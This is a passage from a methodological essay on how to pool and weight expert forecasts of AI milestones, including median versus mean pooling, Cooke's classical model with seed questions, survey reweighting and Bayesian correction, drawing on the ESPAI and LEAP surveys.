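| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| The same, extremised with the best power in hindsight | 0.126 | 0.111 |

Giving more weight to recent forecasts helped the linear pool more than replacing it with any other rule in the table. The gains from extremising are also less reliable than they look, because the power was chosen after the outcomes were known. In an earlier run with a power of 2.5, the Brier score hardly changed, but the logarithmic score worsened from 0.370 to 0.386. Extremising from 36%, the share of questions that had resolved positively, gave a Brier score of 0.106. This is consistent with the argument about starting points, though a forecaster would not have known that share in advance either.

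*Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared a larger set of rules on three datasets, one of which contained predictions about whether published findings in social science would replicate. Most of the rules were linear pools that gave more weight to people who showed signs of good judgement, such as careful reasoning or a willingness to change their minds. The majority of the rules beat the simple average and the median but performed much like one another.

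These tests give some reason to use odds for short-term questions about events, where forecasters are reasonably calibrated and very low probabilities are often informative. They provide little evidence about which rule is best for events decades away, and no comparison of this kind covers AI milestones on that timescale. The rules differ most when experts give extreme answers, as many ESPAI respondents do.

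### What the rules do to ESPAI

ESPAI's published curves are linear pools of the respondents' fitted CDFs. Adamczewski replaced the mean with the median and changed nothing else. For HLMI, FAOL and all four occupations he examined, the median curve starts below the mean curve and later rises above it. The median distribution is therefore more concentrated, with later dates for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones.

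The answers about FAOL show why. For 2040 and 2060, most respondents' curves give very low probabilities, but a minority give high ones, which lifts the mean well above the median. By 2080 and 2100, the curves form two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. For 2500, most curves are close to 100%, but a sizeable minority still lowers the mean. The mean cannot reach 80% while a fifth of the curves remain near zero, but the median passes 80% once just over half of the curves do, however low the others are.

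Other rules fail on these data. A few enormous answers distort quantile averages. Among respondents who named years, the average time until a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, and the average for FAOL was about 784,000 years.

The geometric mean of odds fails for a different reason. It multiplies the odds together, so a single answer of 0%, which means odds of zero, makes the pooled odds zero whatever anyone else said. A single answer of 100% makes them infinite, and if the data contain both, the result is undefined. Many ESPAI respondents typed 0% or 100%. In the group that gave probabilities for fixed years, more than a quarter said 100% when asked whether machines would be able to replace retail salespeople by 2073. The fitted curves add to the problem, because for nearly every year many of them are too close to 0 or 1 to be distinguished from those values in ordinary computer arithmetic.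 Rounding also favours high probabilities, since this arithmetic can store 10⁻¹⁸ but rounds 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ to exactly 1.

The analyst can avoid this by winsorising, which means replacing every answer beyond some limit with the limit itself. The choice of limit then drives the result. Suppose that C had said 0% instead of 3%:

| Lowest and highest probabilities allowed | Geometric mean of odds for A, B and C |
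|---|---|
| 10% and 90% | 43% |
| 1% and 99% | 25% |
| 0.1% and 99.9% | 14% |
| 0.01% and 99.99% | 7% |

The linear pool would be 40% without any limits. Even in a large panel, if a quarter of respondents say 0% and nobody says 100%, each tenfold reduction in the lower limit cuts the pooled odds by about 44%. The answers don't show which limit is right, because nobody knows how small a chance a typed 0% stands for.

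Adamczewski considers winsorising too subjective for a headline result, but uses it to compare the rules. When answers are winsorised to about 10% and 90%, the geometric mean of odds roughly matches ESPAI's published curves. In that sense the linear pool behaves as if no answer below 10% or above 90% could be trusted, which he finds extreme for a survey that asks half its respondents for dates at the 10% and 90% levels. The comparison does not prove that the linear pool is wrong, because if exactly one of several views is correct and nobody knows which, a probability of 0.1% should affect the pool almost the same way as one of 1%.

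Adamczewski's preferred curve uses the median. He picked it mainly for convenience, because taking the median of the probabilities at each year and taking the median of the years at each probability give the same curve. He thought this was probably a theorem but had no proof. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* had already shown that the two methods are equivalent under certain conditions. Adamczewski expects switching from the mean to the median to change the results a lot, but he rates his confidence that the switch is an improvement as "very low" and calls the mean a reasonable option.

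The table compares his curve with his reproduction of the published method. The reproduction gives a FAOL median of 2110, and the published median is 2116.

| Curve | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adamczewski's curve, HLMI and FAOL combined | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |
| HLMI, published method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, published method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |

Adamczewski used the median, merged the two questions and replaced the gamma curves, so these differences don't measure the effect of the pooling rule alone. The new curves made little difference. Nearly all of the change comes from merging the questions and using the median, but the table can't show how much is due to each.

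Adamczewski's curve takes 55 years to go from 20% to 80%, compared with 79 years for HLMI and 792 for FAOL, even though it combines two questions that produced very different answers. Respondents did not agree any more closely than before. The middle half of their curves ranged from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103. Adamczewski shades this range on his chart. A median curve needs this shading because taking the median discards most of the disagreement that a linear pool would show as a wider curve.

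## Should experts be weighted by their scores on test questions?

Equal weights make sense when the analyst has no idea which experts forecast well. In the 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke proposed the classical model, which tests each expert on seed questions and uses the scores to set the weights in a linear pool. In *Expert Elicitation*, Colson and Cooke (2018) count more than 100 expert panels that have used it, in fields such as volcanology, public health and investment banking.

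### From answers to weights

Experts answer the seed questions in the same form as the study's main questions, usually with 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. These three values divide the range of possible answers into four bins. If an expert is calibrated, about 5% of the true values should fall below the 5% quantile, 45% between there and the median, 45% between the median and the 95% quantile, and 5% above that. Once the answers are known, the analyst counts how many true values fell into each bin.

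**Statistical accuracy** is Cooke's measure of calibration. It is a p-value, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, get bin counts at least as far from the expected ones. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, sets out the calculation. With N seed questions, let pᵢ be the expected share of true values in bin i and sᵢ the actual share. The distance between the two is

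D = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

where an empty bin contributes zero. For a calibrated expert and independent questions, D approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve that converts D into a p-value.

Suppose that expert B from the earlier example answers ten seed questions and has bin counts of 1, 4, 4 and 1. Then D is

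20 × [0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05)] ≈ 0.89

which gives a statistical accuracy of 0.83. Expert A has counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3, so six of the ten true values fell outside ranges that should have contained about nine. D is 15.0 and the statistical accuracy is 0.0018.

**Information** measures how concentrated an expert's distributions are. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and the true value, and extends it at both ends, usually by 10%. The background distribution spreads probability evenly over this range. (For quantities that vary by orders of magnitude, Cooke advises spreading it evenly on a logarithmic scale.) If rᵢ is the share of the background in bin i, the expert's information on that question is

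p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

Suppose the extended range runs from 0 to 100 and B's quantiles are 10, 30 and 70. The bins then cover 10%, 20%, 40% and 30% of the range, and B's information score is 0.29. A's quantiles of 20, 35 and 50 give a score of 0.80. An expert who reproduced the background distribution would score zero. The true value affects the score only if it stretches the range, so an expert can get a high information score with a distribution that is narrow and wrong.

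An expert's weight is their statistical accuracy multiplied by their average information, scaled so that all the experts' weights add up to 1. Information scores within a panel usually differ by less than a factor of three, but statistical accuracy can differ by several orders of magnitude, so an expert can't make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges. Many analysts use a variant called item weights, which recalculates the weights for each question using the experts' information on that question instead of their average. For the date of an AI milestone, this would give more weight to experts with narrow distributions, although nobody can yet check whether the narrowness is justified.

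**The cut-off** gives zero weight to anyone whose statistical accuracy is too low. In theory, it makes the weight behave as a proper scoring rule when there are many seed questions, but the theory doesn't determine its level. An analyst may set it at 0.05 or 0.01, or try every possible level and keep the one that gives the pool the highest product of accuracy and information. Optimising it this way often leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

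Cooke argues that adding up a scoring rule such as the Brier score over the questions can miss bad calibration. Someone who gives each of 100 coin tosses a 50% chance of heads gets the same total whether 50 or all 100 come up heads. Cooke's own measure has a different weakness, because it depends only on which bin each true value falls into. *Cooke's Classical Model* (de Nooy, 2025) gives an example in which two experts answer ten questions almost identically, but one of them names the exact true value as the median four times. Those four true values count as falling in the bin below the median, so that expert's bin counts are 1, 6, 2 and 1, and the expert scores 0.39 while the other scores 0.83.

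### How much depends on ten questions

Moving one true value at a time from inside an expert's 90% range to outside it changes the score as follows:

| True values outside the 90% range | Bin counts | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 3, 2, 3, 2 | 0.014 |
| 6 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.0018 |

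B's 0.83 is the highest possible score with ten questions and these three quantiles. Each further miss lowers the score by a factor of about 2.6 to 7.7. A's score is about 460 times lower than B's, and the whole difference comes from four questions.

The table below turns such scores into weights, assuming that C missed three questions and that every expert stays above the cut-off.

| Expert | Bin counts | Statistical accuracy | Information | Weight | Chance of the AI milestone within 10 years |
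|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.0018 | 0.8 | 0.4% | 90% |
| B | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.3 | 72% | 30% |
| C | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 0.31 | 0.3 | 27% | 3% |

The pooled chance is 23%, compared with 41% under equal weights. A's optimism about AI barely affects it because A's ranges on the seed questions were too narrow. But if B had missed one more question and C one fewer, B and C would swap scores and the pooled chance would fall to 11%. If the cut-off excluded everyone but B, the pooled chance would be 30%.

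Chance can easily produce such differences. A calibrated expert has a 7% chance of giving 90% ranges that miss the truth on three or more of ten questions. An overconfident expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time has a 38% chance of missing two or fewer. A common rule of thumb is to have at least five expected observations in each bin, often relaxed to one, but ten questions give an expected half observation in each outer bin. Cooke accepts that ten questions can identify only gross differences between experts. He defends the number as a compromise that doesn't overburden them, and points out that the differences within real panels are usually large.

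Experts' scores differed greatly in a study of how invasive species affect the Great Lakes, which Rothlisberger and colleagues published in 2012. Colson and Cooke report that nine experts answered 13 seed questions on topics such as fish catches and spending on sport fishing in 2006, before US agencies had released the figures. The best expert had a statistical accuracy of 0.45. The worst had about two in a billion but was also the most informative. Two experts received 65% and 35% of the weight, and the other seven received none. On the seed questions, the weighted pool had a statistical accuracy of 0.93, compared with 0.04 for equal weights. The two pools gave similar median estimates of the damage, but the equally weighted pool's 90% ranges were 34% wider on average.

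Analysts can still make errors when the differences are large. Dharmarathne (2020), in *Exploring the Statistical Aspects of Expert Elicited Experiments*, simulated poorly calibrated experts. Cooke's test often failed to detect them, even with a reasonably large number of questions, and their average scores could be fairly high. Such experts may get a lot of weight if they also give narrow ranges.

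A p-value is calculated by assuming that the expert is calibrated. A short test may provide too little evidence against that assumption, so a poorly calibrated expert who has answered only a few questions can still score well. Dharmarathne recommends an equivalence test, which requires positive evidence that the expert is close to calibrated, but collecting that evidence takes many questions. In a simpler version for 90% ranges, the equivalence test clearly outperformed a direct comparison of hit rates only when each expert gave 100 or more ranges, far more than most studies could collect.

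### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Weighting experts by their scores is useful only if the scores differ by more than luck. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, tested this on 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. For each study, they made 1,000 scrambled panels by randomly reassigning the answers to each question among the experts. The real panel's average statistical accuracy beat the scrambled median in 42 of the 49 studies, compared with about half expected by luck alone. It was above the 95th percentile in 20 studies, compared with an expected two or three. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck alone may explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

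This is good evidence that some experts are consistently better than others at answering seed questions, but a short test may still not identify them well enough to improve the pool. Critics have objected that when Cooke first tested the method, he scored the pool on the same seed questions he had used to set the weights. This favours performance weights, especially when the analyst has also chosen the cut-off that maximises the pool's score on those questions.

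Cross-validation removes this advantage by using some of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to score the pool. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, used 80% of the questions to set the weights. With ten questions, they did this for each of the 45 ways to choose eight, scored each pool on the remaining two, and averaged the scores. The table compares their result with others, most of which they review. "Better" means a higher product of statistical accuracy and information.

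| Analysis | Questions used to score the pool | Studies | Result for performance weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooke | The same ones that set the weights | 58 | Better in 53 |
| Clemen, 2008 | One left out at a time | 14 | Better in 9, not statistically significant |
| Lin and Cheng, 2008 | One left out at a time | 28 | Significantly better |
| Lin and Cheng, 2009 | One left out at a time | 40 | No significant difference |
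| Eggstaff and colleagues, 2014 | Every possible split | 62 | Better in 45 |
| Colson and Cooke | 20% left out | 33 | Better in 26 |
| Cooke and colleagues | 20% left out | 49 | Better in 42 |

If the two kinds of weights were equally good, the chance of winning at least 26 of 33 studies would be about 0.001. The rows overlap (the 49 studies include the earlier 33), so they aren't seven independent confirmations. Cooke also wrote or co-wrote three of these analyses, and the studies come from people who had chosen to use his method.

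In response to the weaker results, Colson and Cooke argue that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. If each expert's weight is proportional to the likelihood they gave the data, equal numbers of heads and tails give them 50% each. If the analyst leaves out one tail, heads are in the majority and the first expert's weight rises to 80%. The pool then gives tails a 32% chance when the analyst tests it on the omitted tail. Colson and Cooke add that Lin and Cheng's figures differ substantially from those the standard software produces.

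The bias is real, and leaving out two questions should produce some of it too, which would make Colson and Cooke's own result conservative. But the example also supports the critics, because one toss can cause this much bias only because it can change the weights from 50–50 to 80–20.

In cross-validation, performance weights score higher than equal weights because they produce narrower distributions. In the 49 studies, their average statistical accuracy on the left-out questions was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. In the 33 studies, they had about twice as much information, which corresponds roughly to 90% ranges half as wide. Cooke and colleagues consider this a good trade because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5, and both pools are close to that. But the typical gain is modest. In the 33 studies, the combined score in cross-validation was 1.4 times that of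 equal weights, compared with 3.4 times when the same questions set the weights and tested them.

With ten seed questions, the cross-validation also tests each pool on only two at a time, which is too few to reveal much overconfidence. Colson and Cooke reply that the scores can still differ by a factor of 31, and that the limitation applies to both pools. But a short test reduces differences in statistical accuracy and not in information, so it favours the narrower pool. An analyst who is mainly worried about overconfident AI forecasts should therefore give the 26 wins less weight than one who finds the usual pool too vague to act on.

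Performance weights also seem to improve point forecasts slightly. Over 570 seed questions, averaging the experts' medians typically gave 1.65 times the error of the performance-weighted pool's median, and 1.46 times the error of the equally weighted pool's median. Most of the improvement therefore came from pooling whole distributions instead of averaging medians. Performance weights reduced the error by only about another 12%, and Cooke and colleagues appear to have set those weights using the same questions.

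### Single questions and the case for equal weights

Cooke and colleagues give an example of unstable weights from a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions. Across the 560 ways to leave out three questions, eight experts received weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1. Cooke and colleagues conclude that cross-validation supports the method in general but not the particular weights a study ends up using. An agency that relies on one forecast needs the weights behind that forecast to be right.

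De Nooy removed one expert or one question at a time from the same collection of 49 studies and recorded how the pool's statistical accuracy changed. With item weights, the results became more stable once a study had 17 or more seed questions. With weights based on average information, extra questions did not clearly improve stability. When de Nooy removed experts instead, equal weights were the least stable on average and optimised item weights the most stable. However, an optimised pool gives most experts no weight, so removing one of them usually changes little. Losing the one or two who do have weight could change the forecast completely.

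Equal weights keep lucky test scores from affecting the pool, and they rarely fail badly. In Cooke's list of 58 studies, the equally weighted pool had a statistical accuracy below 0.05 in three. The performance-weighted pool also fell below 0.05 in three, even though its weights came from the same questions. By comparison, about three-quarters of the individual experts in the 49 studies fell below that level. The extra width of a linear pool evidently makes up for much of the experts' overconfidence.

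Performance weights help most when the panel includes someone who is well calibrated. In Colson and Cooke's cross-validation, the combined score was 1.54 times that of equal weights when the best expert's statistical accuracy was above 0.05, and 1.14 times when it was not. About a fifth of the panels had no such expert. Before choosing a pooling method, the analyst can check whether the panel has one and run the cross-validation on the panel's own seed questions. Colson and Cooke suggest that a study could fall back on equal weights if performance weights beat them only on the questions used to set the weights. That seems a sensible rule for AI forecasting, with equal weights as the default and both pools published. Another option, from Dharmarathne, is to shrink the weights statistically to reduce the effect of random error.

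### What could serve as seed questions for AI?

None of the 58 studies on Cooke's list, which covers 2006 to 2021, has a title that refers to AI. The list doesn't rule out later work, but neither ESPAI nor LEAP sets its weights this way. An AI study would have to develop its own seed questions. Cooke and colleagues report that agreeing on a good set can take longer than writing the questions, and that it helps to have a specialist in the subject on the team. A good seed question for AI should meet these criteria:

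- **It resembles the questions the study is really about.** Colson and Cooke warn against almanac questions, such as the population of Venice. Experts answer these no better than other people, and their scores don't predict how well they judge quantities in their own field.
- **The experts can't know or look up the answer.** It can come from a forthcoming report, unpublished data or an unusual subgroup of existing data. Employees of an AI company should skip questions about their employer's unreleased products. This has a cost, because Cooke's software reduces the power of everyone's test to match the expert who answered the fewest questions.
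- **The answer will arrive in time, from a measurement that is unlikely to be revised.** LEAP's baseline for AI-assisted work hours would have been a poor true value, because its source later gave a wide range instead.
- **There is real uncertainty.** If the best systems already score 97% on a benchmark, almost any expert can give a narrow range that contains next year's score.
- **It doesn't depend on the same trend as all the other seed questions.** Cooke's calculation assumes that the questions are independent. If AI improves unexpectedly fast one year, the results of ten benchmarks could all exceed an expert's 95% quantiles together. The formula would count ten separate errors when the expert had really made one.

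The last criterion is particularly hard to meet in AI, because most measures of progress rise together. A set of test questions about several kinds of quantities is safer than a set about ten benchmarks.

| Quantity | Why it could work | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score on a set date | Closest to forecasts of AI ability | Scores reach the maximum, or the organisers correct the test |
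| Computing power used to train a model | Drives many timeline forecasts | Companies may not publish it, so the "true" value is an estimate |
| Price of a given level of ability | Easy to check and can change by large factors | Discounts and changes in how companies charge |
| Revenue | Listed companies publish audited figures | Private companies' figures may come from leaks |
| Adoption by firms | Comes from regular official surveys | Small changes in wording can move the answer |

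Three questions written to these criteria could read as follows:

1. **Benchmark.** "Our team has written 200 programming tasks, which we will not publish. On 1 March 2027 we will run them on the newest general-purpose model that company X offers to the public. What percentage will it solve at the first attempt?"
2. **Price.** "On 1 June 2027, what will be the lowest list price, in US dollars per million output tokens, of any publicly available model that solves at least half of these tasks?" (Tokens are the fragments of text by which AI companies charge.)
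3. **Adoption.** "In the first official business survey that country Y publishes after 1 June 2027, what percentage of construction firms with 50 to 249 employees will report using AI?"

The experts would see a few sample tasks before answering the first question. The team would need to test the tasks on older models to check that they are neither trivial nor impossible. The analyst should use a logarithmic background for the second question because experts may disagree by a factor of ten or more. The third question is about a subgroup because an expert could guess the headline figure by extending a published series. The team should drop this question if the statistics office changes the wording. The first two questions both depend on how capable models become, so a full set would also need questions that don't depend on this.

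Three questions are far too few for setting weights, and even with Cooke's usual ten, the results would be sensitive to single answers. LEAP is better placed than ESPAI to collect enough, because it has a stable panel and short-term questions, so each panellist could build up a record of several dozen answers. Cooke and colleagues advise against measuring uncertainty by sending questionnaires to large numbers of experts and hoping that enough reply, which is close to how ESPAI works.

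LEAP's 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles would also suit the calculation. They create four equally likely bins, so ten questions would give 2.5 expected observations per bin, compared with 0.5 in each outer bin when 5% and 95% quantiles are used. But quartiles give little information about how well someone judges extreme outcomes. To test that, the institute would have to add 5% and 95% quantiles, and it would still need to find out whether people who are good at forecasting next year's prices are also good at forecasting for 2050.

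## Can an expert's background show how to correct the answers?

Performance weights change how much each expert's answer counts, but not the answer itself. If a certain kind of expert tends to be too cautious, an analyst could instead correct those experts' answers. Reweighting also uses personal characteristics, but only to make a sample resemble the experts whom the researchers wanted to ask, so if those experts are biased, the forecast will be biased even when the sample is perfectly representative.

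### Making the sample match the population

LEAP's researchers listed the experts they wanted the panel to represent, and Murphy and colleagues compare that list with the experts who answered the first wave. Effective altruism, which appears in the table, is a movement that aims to direct resources towards improving the world.

| Characteristic | Experts to be represented | Respondents | Respondents after reweighting |
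|---|---|---|---|
| Ties to effective altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |
| Employed by a leading AI lab | 18% | 8% | 16% |
| Living in North America | 60% | 67% | 62% |
| Average age | 40 | 37 | 40 |

If the weights had to match only lab employment, each lab employee's answers would count 18/8 = 2.25 times and everyone else's 82/92 = 0.89 times. To match several characteristics, the researchers used raking, a standard method in opinion polling. It adjusts the weights to fit one characteristic, then the next, and repeats until all of them roughly fit. Raking hardly changed LEAP's results. But 8% of the panel is fewer than 30 people, so doubling their weight makes the forecast depend more on which lab employees happened to reply.

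Which group the average should represent is partly a matter of choice. People from industry made up 36% of those originally invited, but the researchers gave each of the four expert communities a quarter of the weight. Weighting the communities by their share of invitations would have represented a different group.

For ESPAI in 2023, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Industry workers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee. These gaps would distort the forecast only if the missing groups held different views, and most of the characteristics had no statistically significant association with the answers about HLMI.

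Region was an exception, as respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. They made up about 39% of those who forecast HLMI and gave their region, but their true share was probably about 46%, because they responded at a lower rate. Raising their weight to 46% would make the pooled date earlier by roughly 0.07 × 11 years, or less than a year, though medians of pooled curves don't combine exactly. By comparison, the choice between asking about fixed years and fixed probabilities moves the same date by 17 years.

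Reweighting can't help if people decline because of their opinions, since they then differ from respondents of the same age, employer and region. AI Impacts says a tiny informal poll suggested that this might account for about 10% of non-respondents, though it doubts the figure is that high. Even at 10%, the effect on the median would be small. With a 15% response rate, these people would be 8.5% of everyone invited. Suppose they would all have given a zero probability to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction, and that the other non-respondents resemble the respondents. The median for everyone invited would then be the respondents' 45th-percentile answer. Only 42% of respondents gave less than 5%, so the median would still be 5%.

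### Correcting a group's bias

A correction needs a model of how the truth relates to what people say. The usual scale is log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, because adding to it or multiplying it never produces a probability below 0% or above 100%. If p is the stated probability and p* the corrected one, a simple model is

ln[p*/(1 − p*)] = a + b × ln[p/(1 − p)] + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + …

Each z is a trait, such as field, seniority, employer, forecasting record or stated confidence. The analyst fits the coefficients to questions whose outcomes are known. If b is below 1, people's probabilities were too extreme. A positive c means events happened more often than people with that trait said they would.

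Suppose a group of senior academics gave a 20% chance to each of a set of AI developments, and 40% of them happened. The group's odds were 0.25 and should have been 0.67, so they were too low by a factor of 2.67. If the same correction applies to a new forecast of 5%, the odds rise from 0.053 to 0.14, and the corrected probability is about 12%. For expert B from the earlier example, the correction would raise the chance of an AI milestone within 10 years from 30% to 53%. This correction, which is based on errors about other events, would reduce B's median from 15 years to less than 10.

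A different model fits the same record equally well. The group may have no general tendency to say too little, and may simply make all its probabilities too extreme. In that case a is zero and b is 0.29, which also turns 20% into 40%:

| New forecast | Corrected by a shift | Corrected for extreme answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 30% |
| 20% | 40% | 40% |
| 90% | 96% | 66% |

The two corrections move a 90% forecast in opposite directions. The analyst can tell which is right only by checking the outcomes of events to which the group assigned other probabilities.

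Small samples also leave the size of the correction very uncertain. If the 40% came from four events out of ten, a well-calibrated group would do at least that badly about 12% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the true frequency runs from 12% to 74%, so the corrected value of the new 5% could be from 3% to 37%. With 20 events out of 50, the range narrows to between 7% and 20%. A large panel doesn't solve this problem. If 339 experts answer 50 questions, the analyst has almost 17,000 answers but only 50 outcomes, and far fewer independent ones if most of them depend on the same trend in AI.

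The bias must also be stable. Experts who notice they have been too cautious may raise their probabilities themselves. If the senior academics now say 40% where they would once have said 20%, and 40% is right, the old correction would raise their answer to 64%.

ESPAI gives a reason to doubt that such biases are stable. The true date at which HLMI becomes feasible is the same for every wave of the survey, so any change in the pooled date changes its error by the same amount. Between 2022 and 2023, the pooled date moved 13 years earlier. Its error therefore changed by that much in about 14 months, though no one knows how large the error was in either wave. A correction estimated from the 2022 answers would have been badly wrong for at least one of the two waves.

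### Treating the answers as data

A Bayesian analyst asks how likely the experts would have been to give these answers if the milestone were near, and how likely if it were far away. Hartley and French (2020), in *A Bayesian method for calibration and aggregation of expert judgement*, write this as

p(x | answers) ∝ p(answers | x) × p(x)

Here x is the unknown quantity, p(x) is what the decision-maker believed beforehand, and ∝ means "is proportional to".

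Suppose an analyst starts with a 30% probability that a milestone will arrive within 10 years, and an enthusiast predicts that it will. From the enthusiast's record, the analyst thinks the enthusiast would make this prediction 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. The prediction therefore multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, which raises the probability to 39%. If the enthusiast made the same prediction whatever the evidence, the factor would be 1 and the probability would stay at 30%.

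For continuous quantities, Hartley and French build on a model by Clemen and Lichtendahl that widens an overconfident expert's range. If L, M and U are the expert's lower quantile, median and upper quantile, the corrected values are

L* = M − α₁(M − L) and U* = M + α₂(U − M)

The model estimates the two factors from seed questions, and a factor above 1 means that the expert was overconfident. B gave 5, 15 and 40 years. With both factors at 1.5, the range becomes 0 to 52.5 years, and a factor above 1.5 on the lower side would put the 10% quantile in the past. Stretching the range on a logarithmic scale makes more sense for dates, and gives about 3 to 65 years.

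The correction leaves B's median unchanged. Three quantiles contain too little information to correct both the width of the range and its centre, so Hartley and French assume that the median is unbiased. This is a serious limitation for AI timelines, where an analyst may worry less about the width of the range than about a whole group being decades too early or too late. With five quantiles, the model can correct the centre as well, but ESPAI and LEAP each ask for only three points.

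The hierarchical model estimates each expert's factors together with the pattern across the panel, so an expert with only a few test answers gets a correction close to the typical one, while someone with a long record gets a more personal one. A clustering algorithm also groups experts with similar judgements. This matters because shared errors don't average out. If ten experts form two camps of five, and everyone in a camp makes the same error, their average is only as accurate as that of two independent experts. Early Bayesian models had no such groups and didn't correct for overconfidence, and they often produced distributions that were far too narrow.

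Hartley and French contrast Cooke's classical model, which gives a consistently biased expert little or no weight, with a Bayesian model, which can correct that expert's answers and use them. They also mention the objection that experts may feel less accountable for a forecast if an analyst has changed their numbers. But an analyst who knows about a bias and doesn't correct it is ignoring useful information.

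In his thesis, Hartley cross-validated the approach on more than 20 studies. It had higher statistical accuracy than performance weights but was less informative, largely because it widened the ranges of experts who were significantly overconfident. That tradeoff may suit AI forecasting, where false precision seems the greater danger. But Bayesian models are hard to build and can be very sensitive to their starting assumptions. They also need test questions with known outcomes. Without these, the analyst has to guess how a biased expert would answer, and the result will largely reflect that guess.

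### Which traits go with accuracy?

An expert's status is a poor guide to their accuracy. In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman and colleagues asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would do on sets of test questions. The experts largely agreed about who would do well, but their rankings did little to predict who did. Self-ratings and peer ratings seem to measure reputation, which tends to come with experience and publications.

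Cognitive tests and past scores predict accuracy better than an expert's background does. Mellers and colleagues studied 743 people in the US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament, who made more than 150,000 forecasts over two years. People with higher cognitive ability, more political knowledge and more open-mindedness tended to be more accurate, as did those who spent more time thinking and updated their forecasts often. Forecasting skill was also fairly consistent from year to year, so the superforecasters' past scores are informative. However, the questions usually resolved within months, and nobody has shown that the same traits predict accuracy over decades.

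Hanea and colleagues looked for signs of accuracy that an analyst can observe without any test questions. One of their datasets came from a two-day workshop in 2019, where participants, mostly postgraduates and early-career researchers, judged whether 25 published findings had replicated. The analysts tried weights based on a number of signs:

- **Reasons.** People who gave more distinct reasons for their answers tended to have better Brier scores.
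- **Extreme answers.** Probabilities closer to 0% or 100% also tended to score better, with a correlation of 0.33 between the Brier score and the distance from the nearer end of the scale.
- **Precise numbers.** Earlier research had found that the best forecasters say 63% or 67% where others say 65%.
- **Knowledge.** Participants could take an optional quiz on statistics and research methods before the workshop.

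Most of these weights performed similarly in the comparison of pooling rules, but some would be risky for forecasting AI dates. For example, weighting by extremity would favour the ESPAI respondents who typed 0% or 100%, and their confidence may reflect rounding more than knowledge.

An analyst can't use any of these findings to correct experts' answers. If experts with a certain trait make smaller errors, that can justify giving them more weight. But to correct the other experts' forecasts, the analyst would need to know whether those forecasts are too early or too late, and the smaller errors don't show that.

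### How AI experts' forecasts differ by group

Background made less difference in the 2023 wave of ESPAI than one might expect:

| Comparison | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate degree from Asia, or from North America or Europe | Median chance that AI causes extinction or similar | 10%, compared with 5% |
| Industry or academia | The same | 5% in both |
| Much or little earlier thought about the issue | The same | 9%, compared with 5% |
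| Number of citations | Date of HLMI | No significant difference |
| Time in the field | Date of HLMI | No significant difference |
| 20 or more years in the field, or all respondents | Share giving at least 5% to "extremely bad" outcomes | 48%, compared with 58% |

The effect of earlier thought is hard to interpret. Thinking about a topic should improve a forecast, but as Grace and colleagues point out, people may also think about AI's effects because they are already worried. The coefficient for "earlier thought" in the model with traits would mix the two. In any case, only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI might arrive, and 10.3% about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

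Respondents who studied in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who studied in North America in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) analysed forecasts of human-level AI from a separate 2019 survey of authors at two leading machine learning conferences. When they included only personal characteristics, people who had studied in Asia gave timelines 49% shorter than people who had studied in North America. When they added features of the survey, the only significant predictor was the question's format, with people who received fixed probabilities giving timelines 57% shorter than people who received fixed years. The sample was fairly small, so the regional difference may still be real, but an analyst who ignored the format could easily have misjudged it.

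Murphy and colleagues find small and rarely significant differences between the forecasts of LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, though with roughly 70 to 120 people in each group, the comparisons could miss moderate differences. Superforecasters expect slightly less progress than the experts. The public expects much less progress on some questions. In 2025, the median member of the public thought AI would assist with 10% of US work hours by 2030, compared with 18% for the median expert.

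Murphy and colleagues also compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had not. Neither group systematically expected more AI progress than the other. So in this sample, a good forecasting record doesn't indicate which way to adjust an AI forecast.

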